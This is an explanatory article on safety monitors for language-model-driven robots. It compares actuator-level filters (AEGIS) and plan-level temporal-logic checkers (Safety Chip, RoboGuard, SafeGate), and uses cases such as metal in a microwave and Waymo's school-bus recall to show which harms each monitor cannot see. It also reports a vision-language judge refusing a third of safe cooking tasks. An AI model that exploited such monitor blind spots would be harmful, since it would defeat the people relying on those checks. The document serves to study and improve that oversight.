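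The choice of α determines how late the filter acts. With α(h) = 10h, the gripper could keep moving at 0.6 m/s until h fell to 0.06 metres. This is safe if the arm reaches each commanded speed instantly, as the calculation assumes. If the arm can decelerate at no more than 2 m/s², it needs 0.6² / (2 × 2) = 0.09 metres to stop, so it ends up 3 centimetres inside the margin. The filter solves the optimisation correctly at every step, but its model omits the arm's braking limit. A designer can avoid this error by including speed in the state x and braking capacity in the model.

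### AEGIS, a filter on the output of a VLA

Researchers have begun to apply these filters to vision-language-action models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) explains that such a model may output gripper velocities, joint torques or small changes in pose. A filter can adjust any of these outputs before it reaches the controller, without retraining the model.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, which adjusts the gripper's velocity. Before its filter can run, AEGIS has to turn a camera image into geometry. A vision-language model receives the instruction and the image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton". A second model finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply a cloud of points on its surface. After removing stray points, AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest.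 It represents the gripper as another ellipsoid and uses the distance between the two as h. The filter therefore receives the object's ellipsoid but not its name. Each correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, a small part of the 50-millisecond control cycle.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks they built from an existing benchmark called LIBERO. Each of the 16 tasks has two versions, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle directly in the arm's path. They did 50 randomised runs of each version, or 1,600 in total. The VLA was π0.5, and the figures below are for runs in which it could both move and rotate the gripper.

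| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Runs that completed the task | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Task success rose partly because π0.5 on its own often knocked over obstacles, which then blocked its view of the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observe that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusual heights, where it behaves erratically. This may explain the drop, since a long task gives the arm more chances to reach such positions. They also tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm in two tasks, but present those results as a video comparison rather than as success rates.

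Later work on the same problem changes where the constraint acts. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the constraint into the process that generates the VLA's actions, and reports that 82.8% of SafeLIBERO runs avoided collisions and 81.6% completed the task. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) records the corrections that a filter would have made, trains the VLA on them, and then runs it without a filter. The trained model may collide less often, but nothing checks its commands while the robot is working.

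### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS prevents every collision between the gripper and the obstacle, provided that AEGIS has picked the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. In the table above, 31% of the runs still included a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to perception failures: AEGIS chose the wrong object, misplaced it, or discarded so many points that the ellipsoid was too small. Some collisions also involved parts of the arm other than the gripper, which the proof doesn't cover. *VLPSA* (2026) addresses that gap by aiming for full-body safety.

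These guarantees generally depend on reliable sensing, an accurate enough model of the robot's dynamics and a correct description of the unsafe states. Kim and colleagues write that the assumptions about dynamics and unsafe states often do not hold for robots in unstructured environments. The braking example shows how an inaccurate dynamics model can make a filter fail, and AEGIS shows what happens when perception fails.

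The problem of describing the unsafe states is harder to fix with better engineering at this level. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that existing filters assume their constraints are already given in terms of the robot's own state, which usually limits the constraints to geometry. (Their own filter gets further constraints from a language model.) If x contains only positions and speeds, h has the same value for a hot bolt and a cold one, so the filter returns the same command for both.

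The table lists what a typical actuator-level monitor has and lacks, assuming it has no special sensors and receives no labels from the planner.

| Quantity | Does the monitor have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles and speeds | Yes | Encoders measure them |
| Gripper position and speed | Yes | They follow from the joint readings and link lengths |
| Contact force | Approximately | Torque readings depend on where the contact occurs |
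| Weight of a held object | Approximately | It changes the torque needed to hold the arm up |
| Distance to a person | Where sensors cover the area | Another object can block the sensor |
| Shape of an obstacle | If it is in the geometric model | The model may omit it or make it too small |
| Material | No | A steel cup and a ceramic one can have the same shape and weight |
| Contents | No, apart from their weight | A bottle of water and a bottle of bleach can weigh the same |
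| An object's purpose | No | A food container and a chemical container can have the same shape |
| An appliance's state | No | A hob ring gives the same joint readings whether it is on or off |

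## A metal object in a microwave passes every motion check

Suppose someone asks a robot to heat soup that is in an opened steel can with a thin, cut rim. The only difference in a second kitchen is that the soup is in a ceramic jar with the same outer dimensions. The empty jar weighs more than the empty can but contains less soup, so each container weighs 400 grams when the robot picks it up. In both kitchens, an actuator-level monitor that has no special sensors and receives no labels from the planner checks the arm.

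### From the reach to the start button

The table gives the main reading at each step and a limit a designer might set. The numbers are invented but realistic for a small arm.

| Step | Main reading, for can and jar alike | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reach for the container | Gripper speed of 0.4 m/s | At most 0.6 m/s |
| Grasp and lift it | Grip force of 10 N, load of 400 g | At most 30 N and 3 kg |
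| Put it in the oven | 3 cm from the side wall | At least 1 cm |
| Close the door | Push of 15 N | At most 50 N |
| Press start | Push of 5 N | At most 50 N |

During the reach, the geometric model represents both containers as the same cylinder, so the distance calculations also match. Nobody is standing near the arm, so the monitor does not slow it.

The grip force needed depends on weight and friction. A 400-gram container weighs 3.9 N. If the friction coefficient between the finger pads and the container is 0.5, each of the two fingers must press with at least 3.9 / (2 × 0.5) = 3.9 N, so 10 N leaves a comfortable margin. Holding the container 0.6 metres horizontally from the arm's shoulder joint adds about 2.4 newton-metres of torque at that joint, and this is the same for any container of that weight.

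In practice the readings would differ slightly. The wall of a can gives a little under the gripper's fingers, and the larger amount of soup sloshes more when the arm speeds up. A precise gripper might detect either effect. But a plastic tub also gives, and some jars are full, so these signals reflect stiffness and liquid and are only weak evidence of metal.

The gripper comes closest to a surface when it puts the container in the oven. With a required margin of 1 centimetre, h is 0.02 metres, and the rule v ≤ 2h from the glass example lets the gripper approach the side wall at up to 0.04 m/s. The arm is moving straight in, parallel to that wall, so the safety filter does not change the command. The geometric model represents the oven as a box with an open front, just as it would represent a cupboard of the same size.

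The monitor has to allow contact during the last two steps, because the arm must touch the door to close it and the button to press it. Pressing start takes the least force of any step, and it is the step that makes the can dangerous. The force on the fingertip would be the same if the button turned on a radio.

The oven may not catch fire at once, so the last useful moment, T, can come some time after the press. In between, the arm is at rest and its joint readings stay constant in both kitchens. The two records therefore match up to T, so the harm is invisible to the monitor.

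Halting the arm after the press would not help either, since the arm has already stopped. The robot would have to switch the oven off. *Fire Safety Tips for Using Microwave Ovens*, a page from the US National Institutes of Health, advises people to turn a burning microwave off immediately and keep the door shut until they are certain the fire is out. A fallback that reversed the robot's last few actions might open the door while the fire is still burning.

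### Why "no metal" is an imperfect rule

Microwaves pass through glass, paper, ceramic and plastic but reflect off metal. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Microwave Ovens*, the reflection makes food cook unevenly and can damage the oven. Tasting Table's *Is It Ever Safe To Microwave Metal?* quotes an expert who explains that the reflected energy can also concentrate at thin edges, sharp points or crumpled folds, where enough voltage builds up for a spark to jump. James Dickerson, the chief scientific officer of Consumer Reports, warns that this sparking, called arcing, could start a fire.

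The shape of the metal therefore matters a lot, and some metal is harmless. Some ovens come with a metal rack designed for use inside them. Clemson Home & Garden Information Center's *microwave food safety* rules out metal pans unless the oven's manufacturer has specifically approved them. Tasting Table also reports that the US Department of Agriculture allows small pieces of smooth foil to shield thin parts of food, such as the tips of poultry wings. The foil may cover no more than a quarter of the food and must stay at least an inch from the oven walls.

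Advisers disagree about how strictly to limit metal in microwaves. According to the NIH page, people should never use metallic articles or foil, and Dickerson would avoid foil even where a manufacturer allows small pieces. A complete ban on metal would be a simple rule for a robot, but it would also stop the robot from using the oven's own metal rack.

The ban can also miss some dangerous objects. Clemson's list of safe containers includes ceramic dishes only if they have no metallic trim. If a robot's software labels a gold-rimmed bowl "ceramic", the bowl passes a rule that checks only the main material. A more accurate rule would need to account for the metal's shape, its position in the oven and the manufacturer's instructions. The actuator-level monitor in the soup example has none of this information except a rough position.

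### What a scale, a metal detector and a camera would add

The monitor already estimates the container's weight from the joint torques, but weight helps identify metal only to the extent that metal and harmless loads tend to weigh different amounts. In the earlier example of 1,000 loads, 20 of them metal, suppose that 30% of the metal loads weigh about 400 grams and 10% of the others do. A 400-gram reading then occurs with 6 metal loads and 98 harmless ones, so it raises the chance of metal from 2% to about 6%. A more precise scale would barely change this, because some metal and harmless loads do weigh about the same.

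Combining weight with volume gives density, which would distinguish a solid steel block from a solid ceramic one. It doesn't distinguish the can from the jar, because both are hollow and the difference in how much soup they hold evens out their overall densities.

A metal detector in the gripper would provide information that the joint readings lack. A small coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives currents in nearby metal, and can pick up the effect of those currents. Suppose the detector flags 95% of the metal loads and wrongly flags 3% of the others. It would then stop 19 metal loads and about 29 harmless ones, so 39% of its stops would be correct, compared with 2% for a monitor that had only the joint signals. The designer would have to keep the gripper's own metal parts from triggering the detector. It would also flag the oven's rack and miss metal that the gripper never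 came near.

To catch this harm, the monitor would need to detect that the object is metal, identify which box in its geometric model is the microwave, and detect that the microwave is about to start. Detecting metal isn't enough because robots often put cans in cupboards, and the model represents cupboards and microwaves alike as boxes. In a fixed kitchen, an engineer could mark the microwave's position in the model and forbid the arm to carry metal there, but the robot could then never put the microwave's metal rack in place.

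A camera could supply much more of this information. It could show the can's label, its cut rim, the crumples in a piece of foil and, with the door open, whatever is already in the oven. It would not show a fork submerged in the soup, and paint can make metal look like plastic. The can would usually be visible, but a program would still have to recognise the material in the image and could get it wrong.

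The camera helps a motion filter only if the software passes on more than shapes, and AEGIS passes on only shapes. The filter could act if it also received the label "metal", but it would then be checking facts about the object as well as the motion.

### HazardArena's matched pairs

*HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark built from matched pairs like the can and the jar, called safe and unsafe twins. Twins share the same kind of scene, the same starting conditions and the same type of movement, but differ in the object or its destination and in the wording of the instruction. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe twin and on a cooktop in the unsafe one. The benchmark contains 51 risky scenarios in seven categories, including fire, electricity and privacy.

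The safe twin acts as a control. A robot that fails to put the power bank on the cooktop may have recognised the danger, or it may be unable to pick up power banks reliably. If it can put one on a tray, poor handling is a less likely explanation.

Chen and colleagues also record how far each run gets, in three stages:

- Attempt: the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object.
- Commit: the gripper or the object reaches a position from which the outcome is close to irreversible. For the microwave task, this is the oven's front opening or its interior.
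- Success: the robot completes the task, which on an unsafe twin means that it completes the hazardous action.

The commit stage roughly marks the last moment when intervening would help. It can come earlier than that, since a robot that has put a can in a microwave can still take it out before pressing start. But it reveals danger that a success rate would hide. When the instruction was to push something into an electrical outlet, the model NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but reached the commit stage far more often (62% against 46%), so its lower success rate came mostly from failing to finish.

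In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues tested four VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter, NORA and π0) on ten pairs. They trained each model on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones. As a model got better at the safe tasks, it also completed more of the unsafe ones. The table shows results at the end of training for π0, which had the highest success rates. The first two columns of results are averages over all ten pairs, and the last two are for a pair labelled "microwave egg".

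| Stage reached by π0 | Safe twins | Unsafe twins | Microwave, safe | Microwave, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 86% | 80% | 84% | 65% |
| Commit | 66% | 61% | 35% | 11% |
| Success | 36% | 33% | 18% | 7% |

On average, the danger made little difference to what π0 did, but in the microwave pair it reached the commit stage about a third as often on the unsafe twin. π0 may have retained some information about the danger from its earlier training, or the unsafe instruction may have been harder to follow. A lower success rate alone would be weaker evidence of caution because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a robot can carry out most of a hazardous action and still fail at the end through an unstable grasp or a small misalignment.

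They then ran π0 on a real Franka arm with five groups of tasks. Each group had two safe instructions and one unsafe one, with 100 trials per instruction. A soft mannequin stood in for a baby, the power strip was disconnected and the cigarette was unlit. After training on safe tasks alone, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe trials and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. In the group about handing an object to the baby, the figures were 89% and 82%. The averages were low mostly because the tasks were hard for the robot. Where it could do the safe version reliably, it usually did the unsafe one too.

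Chen and colleagues measured what the VLAs did but ran no actuator-level filter on the twins, so the results don't show how many unsafe runs a motion filter would miss. The motions within a pair are also comparable but not identical. A cooktop and a tray may be in different places, for instance, and a filter might pick up that difference without detecting the danger. At least one of the 51 scenarios, moving food past a candle, depends partly on distance, and a motion filter could help there.

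The commit figures provide some indirect evidence because the commit check is geometric. It tests whether the gripper or the object has come close enough to a chosen region. A monitor that stopped π0 whenever this happened would have stopped 61% of the unsafe runs and 66% of the safe ones, which is no better than stopping runs at random. A filter that checked the whole trajectory might do better. A direct test would run such a filter on both twins and compare how often it stopped each.

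### Waymo's school-bus recall

Outside the laboratory, too, a machine can move dangerously without hitting anything. Waymo's robotaxis are not directed by language models, but they also have to decide what to do while avoiding collisions. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses.

Waymo described the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars stopped or slowed for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then moved off while the signals were still active. Waymo had designed them not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and the software then wrongly identified some cars as blocking the bus. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations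 and no collisions, and said the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional as the cars passed.

A check that receives only distances and speeds gets nearly the same readings when a car passes a bus with its stop arm out as when the arm is folded away. But an extended arm means children may be about to cross. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s² needs 10² / (2 × 7) ≈ 7 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a child steps out from in front of the bus 5 metres ahead of the car, the car can't stop in time, even though the collision check works correctly.

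Waymo itself supplied the explanation of the cause and said the sensors were working. Other reports support the basic pattern but make the events sound more serious. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. In one, a car moved off while a student was crossing the street.

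The car as a whole could detect the flashing lights and stop arm, since it had often stopped for them at first. Waymo therefore changed the software rather than adding a sensor. The change may not have been enough. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, and The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

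One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, an error of judgement by a remote worker in Michigan. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent the worker the right question, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without hitting anyone.

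### When the metal is already in the oven

In the soup example, the robot puts the metal in the microwave. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the metal is there from the start and the robot only has to heat some food. The metal object was a spoon in simulation and an aluminium can in a version with a real Franka arm, where the food was corn.

The safe plan has an extra step in which the robot first takes the metal can out of the microwave. If the robot skips that step, it never touches the can, so neither the load on its joints nor a metal detector in its gripper is likely to reveal it. The geometric model may well include the can, but only as an obstacle. A collision filter would then help the robot place the bowl of corn beside the can without hitting it.

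This harm can also get past a check on the plan. Zhan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the robot's plans and used the same model to judge them and give feedback for up to three rounds. The robot failed to remove the metal in all three. In a second setup, feedback came from a program that checked a formal rule, in effect "the microwave is never on while it contains metal". The planner corrected its mistake in the second round by moving the spoon to the counter before heating the food.

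In the hardware version, Zhan and colleagues gave the planner a description of the scene, and the instruction included a warning not to leave any metal inside. What the judge's failure means depends on whether the judge had that description too. "Put the corn in the bowl, put the bowl in the microwave, close the door" is a good plan if the microwave is empty, so a judge with only those words could not have detected the can. If the judge did have the description, it made an error of judgement. Such errors were common in the wider experiment, where the judge passed 95% of the safe runs but missed or misidentified the problem in nearly 83% of the unsafe ones.

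The formal check worked because its symbolic state, supplied by the simulator, included the metal in the microwave. A robot in a real kitchen would have to look in the microwave and recognise the can before any rule about metal could apply.

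## What a plan-level monitor reads and decides

A plan-level monitor can stop a robot from heating a metal can if the monitor's input includes the fact that the can is metal. How the monitor uses that fact depends on its design.

### Instructions, steps and statements about the scene

Besides the instruction, the monitor usually receives the plan's steps and the symbolic state. Each step is an action with its arguments, such as put_in(can, microwave). The symbolic state consists of statements in a similar form, such as metal(can) and on(microwave). The general form of a statement, such as metal(x), is called a predicate, and a monitor's predicates make up its vocabulary. A simulator, perception software or a person supplies the truth value of each statement.

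To check steps the robot hasn't taken yet, the monitor also needs a list of what each action changes. For example, put_in(can, microwave) makes in(can, microwave) true and holding(can) false. Some monitors also receive a camera image, which may show things the symbolic state leaves out.

### Temporal-logic rules

Engineers often write rules for plans in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how statements may change over a sequence of states. The symbol G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The rule "the microwave is never on with metal inside" then says that, for every object x,

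G ¬(on(microwave) ∧ in(x, microwave) ∧ metal(x)).

The table applies this rule to a five-step plan for heating soup in a can. The statement metal(can) is true throughout.

| Step | Can in the microwave afterwards? | Microwave on afterwards? | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| open(microwave) | No | No | Yes |
| pick_up(can) | No | No | Yes |
| put_in(can, microwave) | Yes | No | Yes |
| close(microwave) | Yes | No | Yes |
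| switch_on(microwave) | Yes | Yes | No |

The monitor can run this check before the arm moves. If the soup is in a ceramic jar, metal(jar) is false and the same five steps pass. The monitor can therefore distinguish the two containers that produced the same readings in an actuator-level monitor.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a language model writes a seven-step plan to heat a metal pot. The verifier checks the plan against a rule that a microwave is unsafe if it is on and contains a metal object, and it finds a violation at step 7. It reports the step and the facts that caused the failure, which the system turns into plain-language feedback for the planner.

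Besides rules that forbid a state, *SafeMind* (2025) includes rules about order, such as releasing the pressure in a pressure cooker before opening it, and rules with a time window, such as turning off the stove within two steps. To check the pressure cooker rule, the monitor has to track whether the robot has released the pressure. It can do this with an automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states. *LogicGuard* (2025) explains that software can convert LTL formulas into automata. The pressure cooker automaton needs three states: "not released", "released" and "rule broken". Releasing the pressure moves it from "not released" to "released", and opening the cooker before that moves it to "rule broken".

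The time window in the stove example is measured in steps, which have no fixed length. If one of them is "wait for the water to boil", two steps could take ten minutes. Other logics can express limits in seconds, but Zhan and colleagues left such rules out of their safety tests because current household simulators don't model time accurately enough.

### The safety chip

The idea of checking a language model's robot plans against LTL rules dates to at least 2024, when *Plug in the Safety Chip*, by Yang, Raman and colleagues, described a module that engineers could add to an existing planner. A person writes the rules in English, for example "you must close the fridge if you have ever opened it". A language model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the translation, which is easier than writing the formulas from scratch. Software then combines all the formulas into one automaton.

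When the planner proposes an action, the module works out how the action would change the automaton's state and blocks the action if it would break a rule. A language model then explains to the planner why the action was blocked, and the planner proposes something else. The automaton alone decides whether to block an action, so a poor explanation may waste time but can't let an unsafe action through.

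Yang and colleagues tested the safety chip on 20 household tasks in a simulator, with one to five rules per task and GPT-4 as the planner. In the more realistic of two sets of tests, the planner broke no rules in 30% of runs when it had neither the chip nor the rules. Putting the rules in its prompt raised this to 56%, or 62% when experts reworded them more precisely. With the safety chip, the figure was 94%, and it reached 100% after experts had verified the formulas. In that last setup, the robot still completed 98% of the tasks.

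They then ran two tasks on a real Spot robot with up to ten rules each. The chip again kept every run within the rules. A planner with the same rules in its prompt followed them in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules and in none with more than five. Newer language models would probably follow a list of ten rules better than GPT-4 did, but still without any guarantee.

The 100% figure means the robot never broke the rules it was given. It doesn't measure how many dangers the rules covered. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the module had the correct truth value for every statement and a correct model of what each action would do. In the household tests, the simulator supplied the truth values. A robot that mistook a steel cup for a ceramic one could follow a verified formula and still heat metal.

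### Rules that a second model derives from a map

Someone has to write the safety chip's rules for particular objects and places, which is a lot of work if the robot often enters new buildings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called RoboGuard that derives specific rules from general ones. Before the robot starts, its designers enter rules such as "do not harm others" and "don't block exits", along with a list of the robot's possible actions.

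While the robot works, mapping software maintains a semantic map, which lists objects and regions by name with their coordinates. The map also records which regions connect and where the robot can reach each object from. A separate language model receives the map and the general rules, but not the user's request. It considers each rule in turn and writes LTL formulas about things on the map. In one example, the map contained a person, a drill and a doorway, and the model wrote three rules:

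- G ¬goto(person_1), so the robot must never drive to the person.
- G ¬inspect(drill_1), because the model considered the drill potentially harmful.
- G (goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)), so a robot that goes to the doorway must also leave it.

An automaton then checks the planner's proposal against these formulas. If the proposal passes, RoboGuard returns it unchanged. If it fails, RoboGuard returns a specification that contains only the safety rules, and the unsafe plan doesn't run.

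The automaton enforces the formulas exactly as the model writes them, so it would also enforce the model's mistakes. When Ravichandran and colleagues had the model write formulas for the same map without first reasoning through the rules, it left out the person and banned the doorway altogether.

The formulas also depend on the map. In a test on a real wheeled robot, the map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no specific rules and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, the model wrote a rule against driving to that person. This works if the robot detects people from far enough away. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate, up-to-date map and that LTL may be the wrong language where safety depends on the details of motion.

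In the soup example, the map would contain the names "can_1" and "microwave_1" and their positions. The second model could guess from the name that the can is metal and forbid the robot from switching on the microwave with the can inside. It could not infer from the name "bowl_1" that a dish has a gold rim.

### SafeGate and its contracts

A robot can also refuse a command before planning how to carry it out. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which starts by using a language model to look for physical, psychological, operational and delayed hazards. The model receives the command, a description of the scene, the robot's limits and a profile of the person the robot serves, including, for example, their age group and mobility. It also lists any important facts that are missing.

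A second component matches each hazard to a template in a hand-written library, and then a fixed set of rules makes the decision:

- SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard has no possible safeguard, as when someone tells the robot to throw a knife at a person.
- It asks the user if a critical fact is missing or no template fits the hazard.
- It authorises the command in all other cases.

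For an authorised command, SafeGate turns the matching templates into a contract of invariants, which must hold in every state; guards, which must hold before a particular action; and abort conditions, which stop the robot at once. A contract for the soup might have "no metal in a running microwave" as an invariant, "the door is closed" as a guard on the start button, and "smoke in the kitchen" as an abort condition.

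The planner then writes a plan. Without moving the robot, SafeGate predicts the symbolic state after each step and checks the contract using Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The symbolic state covers object positions, properties such as "hot" and "sharp", the distance to known people, and whether doors are open and appliances are on. SafeGate checks the contract again before and after every action while the robot works.

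Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 commands, of which 83 were safe, 100 were unsafe and most of the rest were ambiguous. They compared it with two language models without SafeGate's structure and two rule-based systems, RoboGuard and SELP.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
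| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

SafeGate used GPT-4o as well, so SafeGate's structure made a large difference to how many safe commands got through. But this test didn't involve the contracts or the solver. Obi and colleagues tried those parts on a real robot but report only qualitative results. They also wrote the first version of the template library and built the benchmark, so the library may fit these commands better than those of an unfamiliar household.

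SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, such as "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" when the system has no information about what is in the bottle. The right response was to ask, which SafeGate did in 28.3% of these cases and GPT-4o alone did in 91.3%. Obi and colleagues argue that SafeGate's structured analysis can resolve some ambiguity, but say that this part needs more work.

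In a further test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous commands in a simulated home. The test included no safe commands, so a system that blocked everything would have done equally well.

Obi and colleagues criticise rule-based checks as "structurally blind" to anything the engineer didn't think of. SafeGate reduces this problem by requesting a new template when it finds an unfamiliar hazard, but its language model has to identify the hazard first.

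### A judge that also gets an image

HazardArena's pairs of safe and unsafe tasks can be used to test a monitor that has no written rules. Chen and colleagues placed a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, between a VLA and the robot. Qwen received the instruction, one camera image and a short label for the planned action, such as "insert" or "pour". It returned a risk score from 0 to 1, a brief reason, and a decision to allow or refuse the action. If it refused, the robot held still.

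The table shows the judge's recall (the share of unsafe scenarios it refused) and its false-alarm rate (the share of safe scenarios it refused).

| Hazard | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Fire | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Chemical | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Privacy | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Food | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Personal injury | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Property | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.10 |

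The judge refused every unsafe fire scenario, but it also refused a third of the safe ones. A household robot that refused a third of ordinary cooking tasks would be annoying, and its owner might switch the judge off.

In the property category, which includes throwing away valuables, the judge never refused. In one recorded answer, it classified the disposal of valuables as harmless and so gave it a risk score of 0.10. The judge's prompt used the phrase "could cause harm" for the next step, and the judge may have counted only injury as harm. A prompt that mentioned lost or damaged belongings might help. Without the property category, the average recall would be 0.90.

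Chen and colleagues also varied the judge's input on a separate balanced set of scenes. With text alone, the judge refused 92% of the unsafe scenes and 25% of the safe ones. Adding the image lowered these rates to 83% and 14%, so the judge raised fewer false alarms but missed more hazards. With the image alone, the rates were 24% and 13%. The low 24% makes sense because a picture of a fork, a tray and a power strip doesn't show where the robot is about to put the fork.

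Each verdict took about three seconds, so the system requested one at the start of the task and another about every 20 control steps, using the latest verdict in the meantime. On a robot that takes 10 control steps a second, 20 steps last two seconds, so each verdict would arrive after the next request was due. The system applied its verdicts mainly before the commit stage, because stopping after that point can leave the robot or an object in an unstable position.

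### A knife on a table

A step that is safe in one room can be dangerous in another. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The robot can complete the task by putting the knife on the table, where the child can reach the blade, or complete it safely by shutting the knife in a drawer.

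The DESPITE benchmark tracks danger with a counter that starts at zero. The action place_on(knife, table) raises the counter if child_near(table) is true and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A plan is safe if it reaches its goal with the counter still at zero, so a program can give the same verdict every time without using a language model.

DESPITE contains 12,279 tasks, with dangers that range from burns to breaches of privacy. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 language models as planners on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The models received statements like child_near(table) but not the conditions that raised the danger counter. Gemini 3 Pro Preview planned best, failing to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous on about 28%. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best safety record and produced a workable and safe plan on 81% of tasks. Claude Sonnet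 4.5 did so on 45%. The tests date from November 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three.

The 18 open-source models produced working plans between 0.4% and 99.3% of the time, and larger models generally did better. Zhang and colleagues measured avoidance of danger separately by running each plan as if all its actions were possible. On this measure, the open-source models scored between 38% and 57%, and larger models did only slightly better. Larger models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

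Irrelevant actions also made the planners less safe. Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 of them to the descriptions of 50 tasks, and the share of tasks completed safely fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points across seven models. GPT-5-mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its share of safe completions fell by 22.9 points. A real kitchen offers many irrelevant actions, so a planner could be less safe there than in the main test.

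These failures were errors of judgement, since the planners had the relevant facts. A plan-level monitor with the same facts and a rule about knives and children would catch the dangerous plan. But it would miss the harm if it had neither the statement child_near(table) nor some other sign of the child.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

A monitor can apply a rule only if its vocabulary can express that rule. In their household tests, Yang and colleagues used seven predicates, which cover the robot's location, whether an object is on or in another object, and whether something is switched on, open, grabbed or touched. None describes temperature, so they can't express the rule "never hand someone a pan hotter than 50°C". If the predicates have the same truth values for a hot pan and a cold one at every step, any formula built from them gives the same result for both.

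An engineer can sometimes use the history of other statements instead. For example, a rule could forbid the robot from handing over any pan that has been on a lit ring. But LTL tracks the order of events, not the time between them, so the rule would still apply the next morning, when the pan was cold. It would also not cover a pan that someone heated before the robot arrived.

The vocabulary also has no predicate for metal. The engineer could write a rule for each metal object by name, which might be practical in a simulated home with about 105 objects, but a new fork would have no rule until someone added one.

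Adding the predicate hot(x), as SafeGate does, makes rules about heat possible, but something has to determine whether each object is hot. A thermal camera could do this for pans in view. Even then, the monitor could not distinguish a pan at 60°C from one at 200°C if both counted as hot, unless the engineer added predicates for different temperatures.

*SafeManip* (2026) describes a much larger vocabulary of 52 statements, with 20 rules for robot arms. Its software computes the statements every 50 milliseconds from a simulator's record of contacts, positions and speeds. These inputs allow rules about motion, but a monitor that uses them is no longer purely plan-level.

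A language model used as a monitor has no fixed list of predicates, so it can draw conclusions that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, it could infer that a pan is hot from the sentence "the pan has been on the hob for ten minutes". But it cannot tell a hot pan from a cold one if the description of both is just "a pan on the counter".

A monitor can also have the right predicate but assign it the wrong truth value. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a test in which software used learned representations of sensor data to judge whether certain events had occurred. The software's F1 score, which combines missed events and false detections, was between 0.80 and 0.85. If the two kinds of error were equally common, a score of 0.80 would mean that the software missed one in five events and one in five of its detections was false.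 Better perception can reduce these errors, but it can't add a predicate that the monitor lacks.

HazardArena's property results have a different cause. The judge allowed both throwing away a wallet and throwing away rubbish, although the instructions gave it enough evidence to tell the two cases apart. A better model or prompt could correct this, but neither would help with the hot pan unless the monitor also received some evidence of its temperature.

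The table assumes a plan-level monitor that receives the instruction, the steps and a symbolic state, but no image or trajectory.

| Information | Does the monitor have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | The instruction is one of its inputs |
| Order of the steps | Yes | The plan lists them in order |
| Names of objects | Yes, for objects in the plan or symbolic state | Nobody may have listed a spoon left in the oven |
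| Material, contents and temperature | Only if the vocabulary covers them | A name such as "bowl" may not reveal any of them |
| An appliance's state | Usually | Many vocabularies include "on" and "open" |
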